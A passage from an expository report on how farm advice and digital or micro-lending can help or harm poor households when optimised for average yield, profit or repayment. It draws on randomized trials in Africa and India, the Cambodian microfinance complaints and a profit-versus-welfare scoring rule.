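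To raise incomes, advice also has to change what farmers do. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,034 households in 113 villages in Malawi. Some farmers received fertilizer advice based on a test of their own soil, others received the same advice and a voucher worth about $100 for any fertilizer at a nearby shop, and a third group received neither. The advice alone had no detectable effect on fertilizer use, yields or returns. Assefa and colleagues cite mixed results from trials elsewhere, including one in Ethiopia where soil-test advice alone raised yields and one in Bangladesh where it made little difference.

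With the voucher, the maize harvest on the tested plot rose by 151 kg, or 19 percent. Farmers mostly bought the two fertilizers they already knew, in the same proportions as the government's standard subsidy package. Of the households that received advice, about 900 were told to apply potassium based on their soil tests, but almost none did. The shops may not have stocked it, or farmers may not have trusted an unfamiliar product.

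At local farm prices, the extra maize was worth less than the voucher. The farmers' profits still rose, mainly because the voucher paid for fertilizer that many of them would otherwise have bought themselves. An evaluator who saw only the larger harvest and the higher profit could easily have credited the soil tests.

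## What does advice tuned to the average season do to farmers in a bad one?

An adviser that maximizes average profit instead of yield still gives a dollar lost in a drought the same weight as a dollar gained in a good year, as Agri-SCHOLAR's reward does. A family with savings can often absorb the loss. For a family whose income barely covers food and other basic needs, the lost dollar matters far more than the gained one, so the family may be right to refuse the option with the higher average profit.

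### Two ways to plant a field

Suppose a farmer can plant her land in two ways. Option A uses hybrid seed and fertilizer bought on credit. After costs, it leaves her with $900 in a good season and $50 in a bad one. Option B is a hardier mix of crops that needs few purchases, and it leaves her with $750 in a good season and $450 in a bad one. Four seasons in five are good, so A averages $730 a season and B $690.

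An adviser that maximizes average income recommends A, which earns the farmer an average of $200 more than B over five seasons. But there is a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that she will have to live on $50 in at least one of those seasons. She could try to save for a bad season, though A pays only $150 more than B in a good season and $400 less in a bad one, so she would have to save the whole difference from almost three good seasons to make up for one bad one. There is a 49 percent chance that a bad season comes within the first three.

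Economists compare gambles like these by their certainty equivalent, the guaranteed income that a person would find exactly as good as the gamble. To calculate it, they have to assume how much each extra dollar is worth to her. A common choice is logarithmic utility, under which doubling her income is worth the same to her whether she starts with $50 or $500. The certainty equivalent of A is then

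exp(0.8 ln 900 + 0.2 ln 50) ≈ $505,

and that of B is about $677. B is worth $172 a season more to her, even though it averages $40 less. The square-root utility from the ten-unit household example, which penalizes low incomes less severely, also favors B, by $684 to $646.

The answer changes if the same farmer can also draw on $2,000 of savings. The certainty equivalents, not counting the savings, are then $706 for A and $687 for B. Her attitude to risk has not changed, but a bad season under A now leaves her with $2,050 to live on.

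### Putting the bad season into the objective

A designer who doesn't want to choose a utility function can use a safety-first rule. These rules start from a floor, an income below which the household faces disaster. The version economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 picks the option with the lowest chance of falling below the floor. Another version maximizes average income among the options that keep this chance under some limit. If the floor is $400 and the limit is 10 percent, both versions recommend B.

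Expected shortfall is the average outcome in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 20 percent. In this example the outcome is income, so a higher expected shortfall is better, despite the name.

| Measure | Option A | Option B | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $730 | $690 | A |
| Certainty equivalent, logarithmic utility | $505 | $677 | B |
| Chance of falling below $400 | 20% | 0% | B |
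| Expected shortfall, worst 20% of seasons | $50 | $450 | B |

Roy's rule counts how often a household falls below the floor but not how far. With a floor of $500, it ranks the two options equally, although a bad season leaves the farmer $450 short under A and only $50 short under B. With a floor of $800, it favors A, because B never reaches $800. That can be sensible advice for someone who will lose her land unless she repays a large debt, but a designer who sets the floor carelessly could push poor families into gambling. Expected shortfall reflects how bad the worst seasons are, but someone still has to choose what share of seasons to average over. The average over the worst 40 percent is $475 for A and $600 for B, but A has the higher average once the share exceeds about 73 percent.

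All of these measures require an estimate of how often bad seasons occur. Under logarithmic utility, B is the better choice only if the chance of a bad season is above about 8 percent. If the true chance is 20 percent, a ten-year weather record still has an 11 percent chance of containing no bad seasons. An adviser tuned on such a record would recommend A no matter how its designers defined risk.

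### Fertilizer and the fear of a failed harvest in Ethiopia

Dercon and Christiaensen (2007), in *Consumption risk, technology adoption and poverty traps*, tested whether farmers avoid fertilizer because they fear the consequences of a failed harvest. They used data on about 1,500 rural Ethiopian households, surveyed four times between 1994 and 1999. Only 22 percent used fertilizer in every round, and many started and then stopped. Most farmers who bought fertilizer in 1999 borrowed the money, at an implied median interest rate of 57 percent a year. Lenders enforced repayment strictly, and farmers who defaulted after a failed harvest could face prison or have to sell livestock.

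Dercon and Christiaensen combined data from about 2,500 cereal plots with about 20 years of local rainfall records to estimate fertilizer's effect in different weather. They simulated an average plot, with and without fertilizer, in years ranging from very dry to very wet.

| Rainfall (percentile) | Yield without / with fertilizer (kg/ha) | Return without / with fertilizer (birr/ha) |
|---|---|---|
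| 10th (very dry) | 440 / 443 | 793 / 544 |
| 30th | 790 / 912 | 1,423 / 1,388 |
| 50th | 889 / 1,106 | 1,601 / 1,740 |
| 70th | 853 / 939 | 1,536 / 1,437 |
| 90th (very wet) | 838 / 899 | 1,509 / 1,365 |

The return is the value of the harvest minus the cost of the fertilizer, at average prices for 1994–99. Fertilizer raises the yield in every row, so an adviser that maximizes yield would recommend it whatever the forecast. But fertilizer raises the return only when rainfall is close to normal. In a very dry year, it adds 3 kg of grain per hectare and lowers the farmer's return by 31 percent. These figures assume she paid cash, so a borrower would do worse. The simulation is least certain for extreme weather, since few of the plots experienced it.

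At these prices, the returns to fertilizer don't look high, although Dercon and Christiaensen describe it as a high-return, high-risk technology. Unfertilized plots do better at six of the nine rainfall levels they simulated. Fertilizer was a somewhat better investment in 1994–95, before its price rose relative to grain. Low profits alone could therefore explain why many farmers didn't buy it, but they can't easily explain why households in the same village, with the same prices and rainfall, made different choices.

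Dercon and Christiaensen estimated how much each household could consume if rainfall fell to the 20th percentile of the local record. A 10 percent drop in rainfall cut consumption by about 2 percent in a household with the typical number of livestock for its village, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 2.7 times as many. Households that could expect to consume more after poor rains were more likely to use fertilizer, and used more of it. The study followed the same households over time to control for lasting differences between them, such as skill or attitude to risk. The value of a household's livestock before planting, which indicates how easily it could raise cash, had no clear effect of its own on fertilizer use. This suggests that fear of a bad harvest mattered separately from any shortage of money to buy fertilizer.

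The estimated effect is modest. Ten percent more consumption in a poor year is associated with less than 2 percent more fertilizer. The estimate comes from observational data, not an experiment, and is statistically weaker when it is calculated from predicted rather than actual consumption.

Caution can also cost farmers income. Dercon and Christiaensen cite earlier research in Shinyanga, a dry district of Tanzania, where farmers with few ways to cope with a bad year grew safer crops such as sweet potatoes and gave up as much as 20 percent of their income. An adviser that always recommended the safe crop could help keep such families poor. Dercon and Christiaensen favor insurance, which makes the riskier option safer. If the farmer in the invented example could pay $170 every season for a policy that paid out $850 in a bad one, option A would leave her with $730 every season. Option A would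 then be at least as good as B on every measure in the table.

### Telling farmers how much returns vary

An adviser could also state the risks and leave the decision to the farmer. VoxDev reports that farmers followed fertilizer advice more often when it included the spread of returns. The finding comes from *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance*, a randomized trial by Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues that covered 792 maize-growing households in 99 villages in northern Nigeria over the 2017 and 2018 seasons.

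In 33 villages, government extension workers gave farmers the standard regional fertilizer recommendation, with no estimate of what it would earn. In another 33, they used a phone and tablet tool called Nutrient Expert to work out a fertilizer dose for each farmer's plot, explained when and how to apply it, and gave the expected return at the current price of maize. In the last 33, farmers got the same plot-specific advice, along with the returns at low, middle and high prices (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of post-harvest prices over the previous eight or nine years).

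| Change after two years, compared with standard advice (per hectare) | Plot-specific advice | Plot-specific advice with three prices |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrients applied | +3 kg (not significant) | +15 kg |
| Maize yield | +0.19 tonnes | +0.37 tonnes |
| Production costs | +8,237 naira | +12,414 naira |
| Net revenue | +7,454 naira (not significant) | +20,827 naira |

Farmers who saw a range of returns invested more than those who saw a single figure, so disclosing risk doesn't always make people more cautious. A farmer given no figures may imagine worse odds than the real ones. VoxDev suggests that being open about variation may also make the advice more credible.

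The prices farmers saw in 2017 also suggested more room for gain than for loss, with the low price 18 percent below the middle one and the high price 31 percent above it. Farmers heard nothing about the weather, because Nutrient Expert couldn't use rainfall records. If an adviser had shown an Ethiopian farmer that fertilizer adds 3 kg of grain in a drought, she might well have bought less. *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023), which covers the same trial, points out that information of this kind doesn't reduce price risk. A farmer who spends more because of it has more to lose if prices collapse.

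The effects were small. Net revenue rose by about $69 per hectare, or 14 percent. Farmers who saw the three prices had started about 148 kg of nutrients per hectare below the recommended dose, and their increase closed only a tenth of that gap. Oyinbo and colleagues also quote an increase of 25 percent, but that applies only to farmers who began below the recommended dose, and the increase for the whole group was 15 percent. After two years, only households in the wealthier half of the sample had clearly increased their fertilizer use. Poorer farmers may have lacked the cash or feared a loss, but we can't tell which from the trial.

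Two of the same researchers are now testing risk information in an AI adviser. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, registered a trial in June 2026 with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, again in northern Nigeria. All of them can use a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, and chance divides the villages into four groups of 60:

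- In the first group, the chatbot recommends a fertilizer package and gives rainfall forecasts and expected returns, all as single figures.
- In the second, it also explains how harvests and prices vary, gives returns under several scenarios, and adjusts its guidance on profitability for risk.
- The third group has this risk-aware chatbot and a short video about risk and the questions that the chatbot can answer.
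- The fourth has the risk-aware chatbot and an investment game with real incentives, in which farmers choose how much fertilizer to buy, see how the season turns out, and get a nudge to ask about the likelihood of different returns.

The trial runs until the end of 2027. Every group has the chatbot, so the trial can show whether stating risk improves AI advice, but not whether AI advice is better than none. Its main outcomes are fertilizer investment and management; farmers' trust, satisfaction and sense of agency; and yield and gross margin. Investment will be hard to interpret on its own, since the right response to a warning may be to buy less fertilizer. The public registration lists no measure of food consumption, debt or livestock sales, which would show how families fared in a bad season.

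### Advice that follows the weather in Odisha

Advice that aims to improve production can also protect farmers in bad weather. Ama Krushi is a free phone service for farmers in Odisha, a coastal Indian state that has had at least one flood, cyclone or drought every year since 2010. The service sends recorded advice every week, and farmers can call to leave questions, which local agronomists answer within a few days. For *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), Cole, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers and offered the service to a random half. They surveyed the first 5,204 recruits about the main growing seasons of 2021 and 2022.

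On average, the service raised yield by 1.7 percent and the total harvest by 4.1 percent. The gains were larger where the weather was bad. In 2021, concentrated heavy rain submerged fields in 40 percent of the study's administrative blocks, and farmers there with access to the service harvested 9 percent more than those without it. In 2022, in areas with too little rain, access cut the chance of losing more than half the crop by 21 percent. The 2022 result holds up well after the researchers correct for having tested many outcomes, while the 2021 result is only marginally significant.

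Timing probably explains much of this. A package of practices issued before planting can't account for rain that falls months later, but a weekly message can. *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* (Cole and Harigaya, 2025) gives the examples of telling farmers to harvest early before a forecast downpour and sending pest advice based on other farmers' reports. Harvesting early costs little or nothing extra, so it reduces the damage from a bad season without increasing what the farmer can lose, whereas buying fertilizer on credit increases it.

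The service had no measurable benefit for farmers hit by sudden river flooding early in the 2022 season. Satellite estimates of yield, which covered all the farmers, showed a gain in 2021 but none in 2022. Cole and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the satellite and survey results to outdated plot measurements. Their profit data are imprecise, and they estimate that measuring profit well would have taken a survey about ten times larger. Cole and Harigaya use those data in a column to claim that the service generates $9 to $15 of profit per dollar. The column is sponsored content from Precision Development, the nonprofit that developed the service with the state government. Harigaya and another of the study's four researchers work there, and Cole sits on its board.

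Ama Krushi's designers based it on an earlier phone service for cotton farmers in Gujarat, which did less well. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, found that farmers trusted the earlier service and adopted the inputs it recommended, but found no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits.

### Rwanda's crop targets

Farmers in Nigeria and Odisha could ignore advice that didn't suit them, but many farmers in Rwanda had no such choice. From the late 2000s, the Rwandan government's Crop Intensification Program aimed to raise output of a few approved crops. It involved no AI, but it shows what can happen when an organization pursues measured output and the people affected can't refuse. The government decided which crops farmers in each area should grow each season, choosing from six food crops (including maize, beans and potatoes) and cash crops such as tea.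 Local officials had production targets to meet. Farmers who didn't comply risked fines or losing their land.

The program succeeded by its own measures. Between 2007 and 2011, average fertilizer use rose from 8 to 23 kg per hectare, and the share of households using the seed it supplied rose from 3 to 40 percent. Production of all six food crops beat the national targets in 2008. The country's poverty rate fell from 57 percent in 2006 to 45 percent in 2011.

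Dawson, Martin and Sikor (2016), in *Green Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa*, studied how farmers had fared by interviewing 165 randomly selected households in 2011 and 2012. The households were in eight villages in the mountainous west, one of the poorest parts of the country. Almost all farmers there had traditionally grown several crops together, which ripened at different times. One farmer said that beans and cassava used to share a field, so the family could eat the beans while the cassava ripened. With a single crop, hunger began as soon as the beans ran out. The new single-crop system could produce more food over a year and still leave longer gaps between harvests. Tea left an even longer gap because the bushes take three to four years to mature, and households had to borrow to pay for weeding in the meantime.

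| Share of households | Landless laborers | Resource-poor workers | Better-off farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began using chemical fertilizer | 16% | 30% | 53% |
| Took bank credit | 4% | 14% | 28% |
| Gained land | 2% | 14% | 38% |
| Lost land | 36% | 21% | 33% |
| Went without food at least one day a month | 75% | 27% | 13% |

The first four rows show changes over about ten years, and the last shows the situation at the time of the interviews. Landless laborers and resource-poor workers made up 72 percent of the sample. Many of these households couldn't afford the fertilizer that the approved seed needed, or wouldn't borrow for it because they had no crop sales to repay a loan with. They had to plant the seed anyway, at a higher risk of crop failure. Some sold land to wealthier neighbors because they expected the government to take it without compensation.

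The program's supporters expect higher output to reduce poverty gradually, through cheaper food and more jobs outside farming, so a study in its first years could record the harms and miss the benefits. The study covered eight villages in difficult terrain, which don't represent the whole country, and had no comparison villages. The program reached the study areas only from 2010, so it can't explain all the changes since 2003. Households also faced rising food prices, new housing rules, and a health insurance premium that tripled in 2011. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge these causes, though the people they interviewed regarded the farm policies as a major one.

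The national figures don't isolate the program's effect either, because poverty fell during a period of general economic growth. Both accounts may be accurate. A family that loses its field and buys food with wages can consume more than before, and so count as less poor, while depending on casual work and on food prices it can't control. Neither maize tonnage nor a year's consumption measures how long that family could feed itself if the work stopped.

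## Does a loan that is repaid leave the borrower better off?

A small loan can help a family get through a week without work, or it can leave them with a debt they can repay only by eating less. The lender may record either loan as repaid in full, so repayment alone doesn't show whether the household gained. Borrowers do have a stake in repayment, since a lender that keeps losing money stops lending.

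### How a phone-based lender decides

Someone who wants a digital loan downloads the lender's app, fills in a short form and lets the app read data on the phone. In *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) list travel patterns, social networks and past transactions among the data lenders use. A machine-learning model turns these into a credit score, which estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. If the score is high enough, the money reaches the applicant's mobile wallet within minutes, with no loan officer involved. Loans range from a few dollars to several hundred and run for a few weeks or months. Interest often exceeds 100 percent a year.

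Lenders usually start with small loans. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, studied a Nigerian lender whose loans run from about $2.60 to $528, typically for 28 days at 15 to 22 percent a month. Customers who repay qualify for gradually larger loans, and those who default can't borrow from that lender again. Starting small lets the lender learn who repays while risking little money, but repayment raises a customer's limit whether or not the loan helped them.

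When a payment is late, some lenders add a fee or automatically take the money from the borrower's mobile account. Others send reminders, report the borrower to a credit bureau or contact her relatives.

### What a repayment record leaves out

Suppose four people each borrow $20 and owe $24 a month later. The last column of this invented example compares each borrower with how she would have done without the loan.

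| What the borrower does | Lender's record | Change for the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Buys stock for a market stall and sells it for $30 | Repaid | +$6 |
| Buys food, though a relative would have lent her the money free | Repaid | −$4 |
| Buys food, then hurriedly sells hens worth $35 for $24 to repay | Repaid | −$15 |
| Buys medicine, recovers in time to earn an extra $30, repays only $10 | Default | +$20 |

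A lender that ranked these customers by repayment would put the fourth last, although she gained the most (unless losing access to future loans costs her more than $20). It would offer the second and third more money next month. To score loans by predicted benefit, the lender would have to estimate the last column, which it never observes.

Even the default rate depends on what the lender counts. In the Nigerian study, 7 percent of loans ended in default, but 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once. The Kenyan lender that Chen and colleagues studied reports a default rate of 5 percent, counting only loans still unpaid a year after they were due. *Fintech for the poor?* (Kim and Duvendack, 2025) cites a 2021 household survey in Kenya that found default rates of 51 percent among people with loans from mobile banking services and 46 percent among those with loans from financial technology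 companies. The survey measured defaults among people rather than across one lender's loans, and defaults had risen during the pandemic, so its figures and the lender's may all be right.

### Random approval in Nigeria and Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran a randomized trial of 46,937 new applicants with the Nigerian lender in 2019 and 2020. Half got automatic approval whatever their credit score, unless the application looked fraudulent. The other half needed a score above the usual threshold. Interviewers phoned applicants about three months later, and the analysis covers 1,618 of them.

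Among applicants who scored below the threshold, automatic approval raised borrowing from the lender by about $30. It also raised their subjective wellbeing, an index of life satisfaction and symptoms of depression, by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly because they reported less depression. Approval had no significant effect on income, spending, savings or the ability to cope with a shock, and Björkegren and colleagues can rule out large gains or losses in all of these except savings. Selecting on predicted repayment would therefore have excluded people who benefited from approval, at least in subjective wellbeing.

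An effect this large from $30 of credit calls for some caution. It is more than twice the average effect on mental health of cash transfer programs, which gave people about 11 times as much money. Fewer than one in twenty of those invited completed the survey. At the time, 46 percent of the credit was still unpaid, so many respondents had had the benefit of the money but had not yet had to repay it. But 94 percent said they didn't regret borrowing. Approval also led people to borrow less from friends and family, and Björkegren and colleagues suggest that this self-reliance may have improved their mood.

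Since April 2018, a lender in Kenya has been approving a small random share of rejected applicants to test its scoring model. Chen and colleagues compared 5,023 of these borrowers with rejected applicants who had similar scores and applied at about the same time. The borrowers took an average of 4.5 loans over 158 days. Relative to the comparison group, their self-reported monthly income rose by 20.8 percent and they became 23.5 percent more likely to have work. According to their phone data, they also traveled to 9.4 percent more cities, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of greater wealth.

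These gains are much larger than the Nigerian ones, but the study leaves out the borrowers most likely to have suffered. The lender recorded income only when someone applied for a loan, and it accepted new applications only from people who had repaid their last one. Anyone who stayed in default is therefore missing. Suppose 60 out of 100 borrowers gain $20 each and repay, while 40 lose $40 each and default. Borrowers lose $4 on average, but a study of only those who come back would find an average gain of $20.

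Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample excludes defaulters. Looking only at people who reapply could also bias the results in other ways, so they also used data that the app collects whether or not someone reapplies, and found similar results for travel and transactions. Those data still miss people who deleted the app, some of them perhaps to avoid the lender.

The Kenyan gains were largest among people who borrowed the most. This isn't good evidence that larger loans help, because the lender bases loan sizes partly on repayment history. The Nigerian trial avoided this problem by randomly setting the maximum first loan between about $3 and $36, and larger offers had no significant effect on wellbeing.

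### Late fees in Malawi

Kutchova, a loan service on Airtel Malawi's mobile network, made its profit from people who repaid late. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson studied its 2019 relaunch in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (2021). A scoring firm used mobile money records to give 590,000 customers a "predicted profitability" score, and only those above a threshold qualified. Most who qualified could initially borrow about $1.40 for 15 days.

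Brailovskaya and colleagues compared customers just above the threshold with similar customers just below it, who couldn't borrow. Of those just below, 55 percent were satisfied with their finances, and access to loans raised this share by 12 percentage points. Access had no clear effect on food security, savings or preparation for emergencies. Large effects were unlikely, since access raised borrowing by only about $2 per person over nine months.

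Borrowers repaid only 38 percent of Kutchova loans in full and on time. They repaid another 47 percent in full but late, 4 percent in part, and 11 percent not at all. Judged by final repayment alone, 85 percent of the loans were successes, though more than half of those had incurred late fees. Every borrower owed a fee of 10 percent. Missing the deadline raised the total fee to 22.5 percent, and going another 15 days without repaying raised it to 32.5 percent.

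The published terms listed a late fee of 2.5 percent, but the actual fee was 12.5 percent. New borrowers learned this only from a text message sent 22 hours before the deadline. Some had enough money in their mobile accounts to pay on time but didn't transfer it. After the deadline, Airtel added the late fee and then took the money from their accounts.

Brailovskaya and colleagues calculate that the lender would have lost money if it had charged the late fee it advertised. On a loan of 1,000 kwacha, it collected 100 kwacha in fees from a punctual customer and 325 from one who repaid in full more than two weeks late. A model that predicted profit accurately could therefore rank the second customer above the first. The scoring firm did not disclose its formula, so it isn't clear whether Kutchova's model did this.

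In a separate randomized trial, explaining the loans' costs led more customers to borrow. Some customers took a 15-minute phone lesson about the interest, the deadline and the existence of late fees. The lesson raised the share who borrowed over the next three months by 4 percentage points, from 25 percent in the control group. Many said they had learned that the loan was cheaper than they expected if they repaid on time. Customers who took the lesson became slightly more likely to repay each new loan on time, but because they borrowed more, the share who had defaulted on their latest loan rose by 1.7 percentage points, from 14.9 percent. The lesson benefited the lender, but its effect on borrowers is unclear.

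*The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) reviews the Nigerian and Malawian studies and a study of M-Shwari in Kenya. The Kenyan study found that access to loans helped households cope with unexpected losses of income, and none of the three found statistically significant harm. The average effects of digital credit are therefore mostly neutral or positive over periods of about three months to a year and a half.

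Some borrowers may gain and others lose even when the average effect is near zero. The evidence also comes from major lenders, which may be more trustworthy than the rest of the market, and from customers who are better off than most people in their countries. The Malawians near the threshold averaged more than 11 years of schooling, compared with under five nationally. Poorer borrowers may be less able to absorb a late fee.

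### Reminders, repayment plans and stress

*Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, by Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with borrowers who were 90 to 150 days late repaying a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa. The trial tested the wording of text messages, not an algorithm. One group got generic weekly reminders. The other groups got a plan to repay in four weekly installments, a notice that repaying would let them borrow again, or both.

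With generic reminders, 16 percent of borrowers paid something, compared with 25 percent with a repayment plan. Borrowers with the plan were also 41 percent more likely to clear the whole debt. The plan restored access to credit for those who repaid, but it didn't otherwise improve borrowers' welfare. The notices about future loans did not raise repayment on average and may have worsened borrowers' stress and financial security. Burlando and colleagues suggest that the notices reminded people of credit they couldn't get.

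The generic reminders also increased repayment, which was much lower among borrowers whom the researchers left alone. Because nobody contacted that group, the trial can't show whether generic reminders cause stress too.

### Debt shaming in Kenya

Some digital lenders use the data on a borrower's phone to collect the debt as well as to score her. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) analyzed 434 loan apps from Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia, Pakistan and the Philippines. Several transmitted sensitive data, such as contacts, text messages or location, before the user had signed up. A lender with a borrower's contact list can threaten to tell her family, friends and employer that she hasn't paid.

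Harassment by lending apps often leads Kenyan borrowers to repay before they pay for essentials, according to Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts*. The article describes messages that mocked one borrower as a "champion of debts" and berated another over 432 shillings, about $3.35. In more extreme cases, lenders sent bulk messages telling a borrower's contacts that the borrower was a scammer. Digital borrowers in Nairobi's informal settlements told Kim and Duvendack that aggressive collection caused them mental distress. Kenya's central bank can now revoke the licenses of lenders that harass borrowers' contacts, but many unregulated apps still operate.

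These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Complaint figures won't show that either. 60 Decibels' *2025 Microfinance Index* (2025), a survey of microfinance clients, found that most harassment goes unreported because few clients know how to complain. It also found that users of digital-only services are twice as likely to report unexpected fees.

A lender judged by repayment has a reason to shame borrowers if shaming gets them to repay. If a woman skips meals to repay her loan so that the lender will stop messaging her relatives, the loan counts as a success, and a scoring model trained on her record would rate similar people as good risks. The Kenyan lender in Chen and colleagues' study doesn't contact defaulters' friends and family, so its customers' gains may not extend to people who borrow from lenders that do.

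### The same target without an algorithm

In the next two cases, loan officers pursued repayment in person, without phone-based scoring. The first is the 2010 microfinance crisis in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Lending had grown so fast that many people borrowed from several lenders at once. Default rates rose, and there were multiple reports of suicides among borrowers. That October, the state government prohibited most of the lenders' activities. *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), by the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), recounts this history. CAO is the watchdog of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private investment arm.

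Lenders' agents allegedly urged clients to kill themselves so that life insurance would cover the debt. Such reports can't establish how many deaths debt caused, but the crisis illustrates a weakness in repayment figures. While new loans are easy to get, a borrower can repay each lender by borrowing from another, so every lender's records may show full repayment as her total debt grows.

CAO focuses mainly on Cambodia, where lenders secure most microfinance loans with the borrower's land. The average loan grew from $409 in 2006, about two-thirds of the country's annual output per person, to $4,578 in 2023, nearly twice annual output per person. CAO investigated a complaint made on behalf of 18 people who had borrowed from six lenders that IFC funded directly or indirectly.

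| What the borrowers reported | Number out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Sold land or other assets that earned them income | 15 |
| Put off medical treatment or suffered in their mental health | 12 |
| Took children out of school to help repay | 10 |
| Family members moved away to find work | 7 |
| Cut the quality or quantity of meals | 6 |

One farmer sold 12 hectares to repay debts of $20,625, then gave up farming to work in construction alongside a 13-year-old child. The borrowers sold their land themselves, without court proceedings, and many said they did so because they feared the lender would sell it for less. To the lender, such a sale can look like an ordinary repayment.

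Eighteen people who complained aren't a representative sample of borrowers. Two larger surveys in 2022 and 2023, commissioned by Cambodia's microfinance association and the German development ministry, covered 4,650 households in total. Each found that about 6 percent of borrowers had sold land to repay loans. Some of them might have had to sell land even without a loan, for example to pay for medical care. CAO also says that microfinance has raised living standards for many poor households.

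The lenders reject the broader criticism. In The ASEAN Post's *Cambodia’s Microloan Sector Under Scrutiny*, the head of LOLC Cambodia says the company has written off more than $4.5 million for 4,600 hardship cases, and ACLEDA Bank calls a report by the two organizations behind the complaint "too politicised and baseless." IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) accepts that the harms are serious but blames gaps in regulation and wider economic hardship rather than any single loan from an IFC client. Complainants had often borrowed from several formal and informal lenders over many years. IFC also points out that the lenders couldn't check the cases because they never saw the details. The complainants had asked CAO to keep their identities confidential because they feared reprisals.

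CAO concluded that IFC had broken its own social policy by failing to protect borrowers. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) reports that IFC's board rejected that finding in June 2026 and that CAO's head resigned the next day. The dispute was largely about whether the policy covers microfinance borrowers. The board did not deny that the 18 had suffered, and Kiri Post's *IFC to Help Resolve Cambodian Debtors’ Problems* reports that it approved a plan to help them. But the board also barred CAO from taking new complaints about microloans, which closed one of the few ways to discover harm hidden by a good repayment record.

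Lenders' own reports were a poor substitute. Amret, one of the six, told IFC that it had received no grievances between 2014 and 2018. But IFC also received reports, through its other investments, that Amret had dealt with thousands of complaints and inquiries in 2015.

### Loan officers who hold back their best clients

Paying staff for repayment can also hold back borrowers who are doing well. Rigol and Roth (2021), in *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microfinance*, studied a large Chilean lender that offers both microloans and larger, more flexible loans. The lender relies on its loan officers to endorse clients for the larger loans, but officers are paid according to the size of their portfolio and how well their clients repay. An officer who endorses a reliable client loses her from the portfolio, so officers have the most to lose by endorsing the clients who are most ready for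 a larger loan.

In *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microcredit*, Rigol and Roth (2023) report an experiment that changed the pay of 243 loan officers to reduce the penalty for losing good clients. The officers then endorsed more borrowers for larger loans. Borrowers endorsed after the change repaid these loans more reliably than those endorsed before it, and their businesses grew more, which suggests that officers had been holding back their most qualified clients. The newly endorsed borrowers were also 34 percent more profitable for the lender, so the old pay scheme had therefore cost it money.

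This case, too, involved loan officers rather than an algorithm. The officers knew which clients were ready for more credit, but under the lender's pay scheme they earned less if they shared that knowledge. An app that automatically raises a borrower's limit avoids this conflict, because no employee loses pay when her limit rises. But the app records only that she repaid, whereas a loan officer who visits her stall may also know whether she could put a larger loan to good use.

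## What would a lender give up by scoring loans for borrower welfare?

A lender could give each applicant two scores, one for the profit it expects from the loan and one for how much better or worse off the loan would leave her. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, set out a simple way to combine them. Let p be the predicted profit and w the predicted change in the applicant's welfare. The lender approves the loan when

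(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 only profit counts, and at α = 1 only welfare does. The choice of α is a choice of welfare weight, so no algorithm can settle it.

### Four applicants

In this invented example, both p and w are in dollars, and the last three columns give the combined score.

| Applicant | p | w | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
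| A | +6 | +4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| B | +1 | −15 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −7.0 |
| C | −1 | +12 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| D | −8 | +10 | −8.0 | −6.2 | 1.0 |
| Approved | | | A, B | A, C | A, C, D |

A lender that cares only about profit lends to B, who will probably repay but end up $15 worse off, and refuses C, who would gain $12 but cost the lender $1. At α = 0.1, the lender refuses B and lends to C. D gets a loan only when α is above about 0.44, because lending to D is expensive.

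As α rises from 0 to 1, the lender moves through four policies.

| Approved | Total profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $7 | −$11 |
| A only | $6 | $4 |
| A and C | $5 | $16 |
| A, C and D | −$3 | $26 |

These four policies form the Pareto frontier, since none can be changed to raise borrowers' welfare without lowering the lender's earnings, or to raise earnings without lowering welfare. Lending to A, B and C isn't on the frontier, because it earns the same $6 as lending to A alone but adds $1 of welfare instead of $4.

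The first dollar of profit that the lender gives up adds $15 of welfare, the second adds $12, and the next $8 together add only $10. Rolf and colleagues prove that returns diminish in this way along any such frontier. They also found the pattern in data on 39,817 YouTube videos, where engagement, calculated from view counts, stood in for profit and predicted quality stood in for welfare. Starting from the policy with the most engagement, giving up 0.1 percent of engagement raised average quality by 1.1 percent. Much further along the frontier, giving up 5.2 percent of engagement raised quality by only 0.3 percent.

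The value of α also determines how much the lender will lose to make a borrower a dollar better off. The limit is 11 cents at α = 0.1 and a dollar at α = 0.5. These amounts apply only because p and w are both in dollars here. If w is a score for mood or life satisfaction, the same α can mean a generous lender or a stingy one, depending on the score's scale.

### Why welfare is harder to predict than repayment

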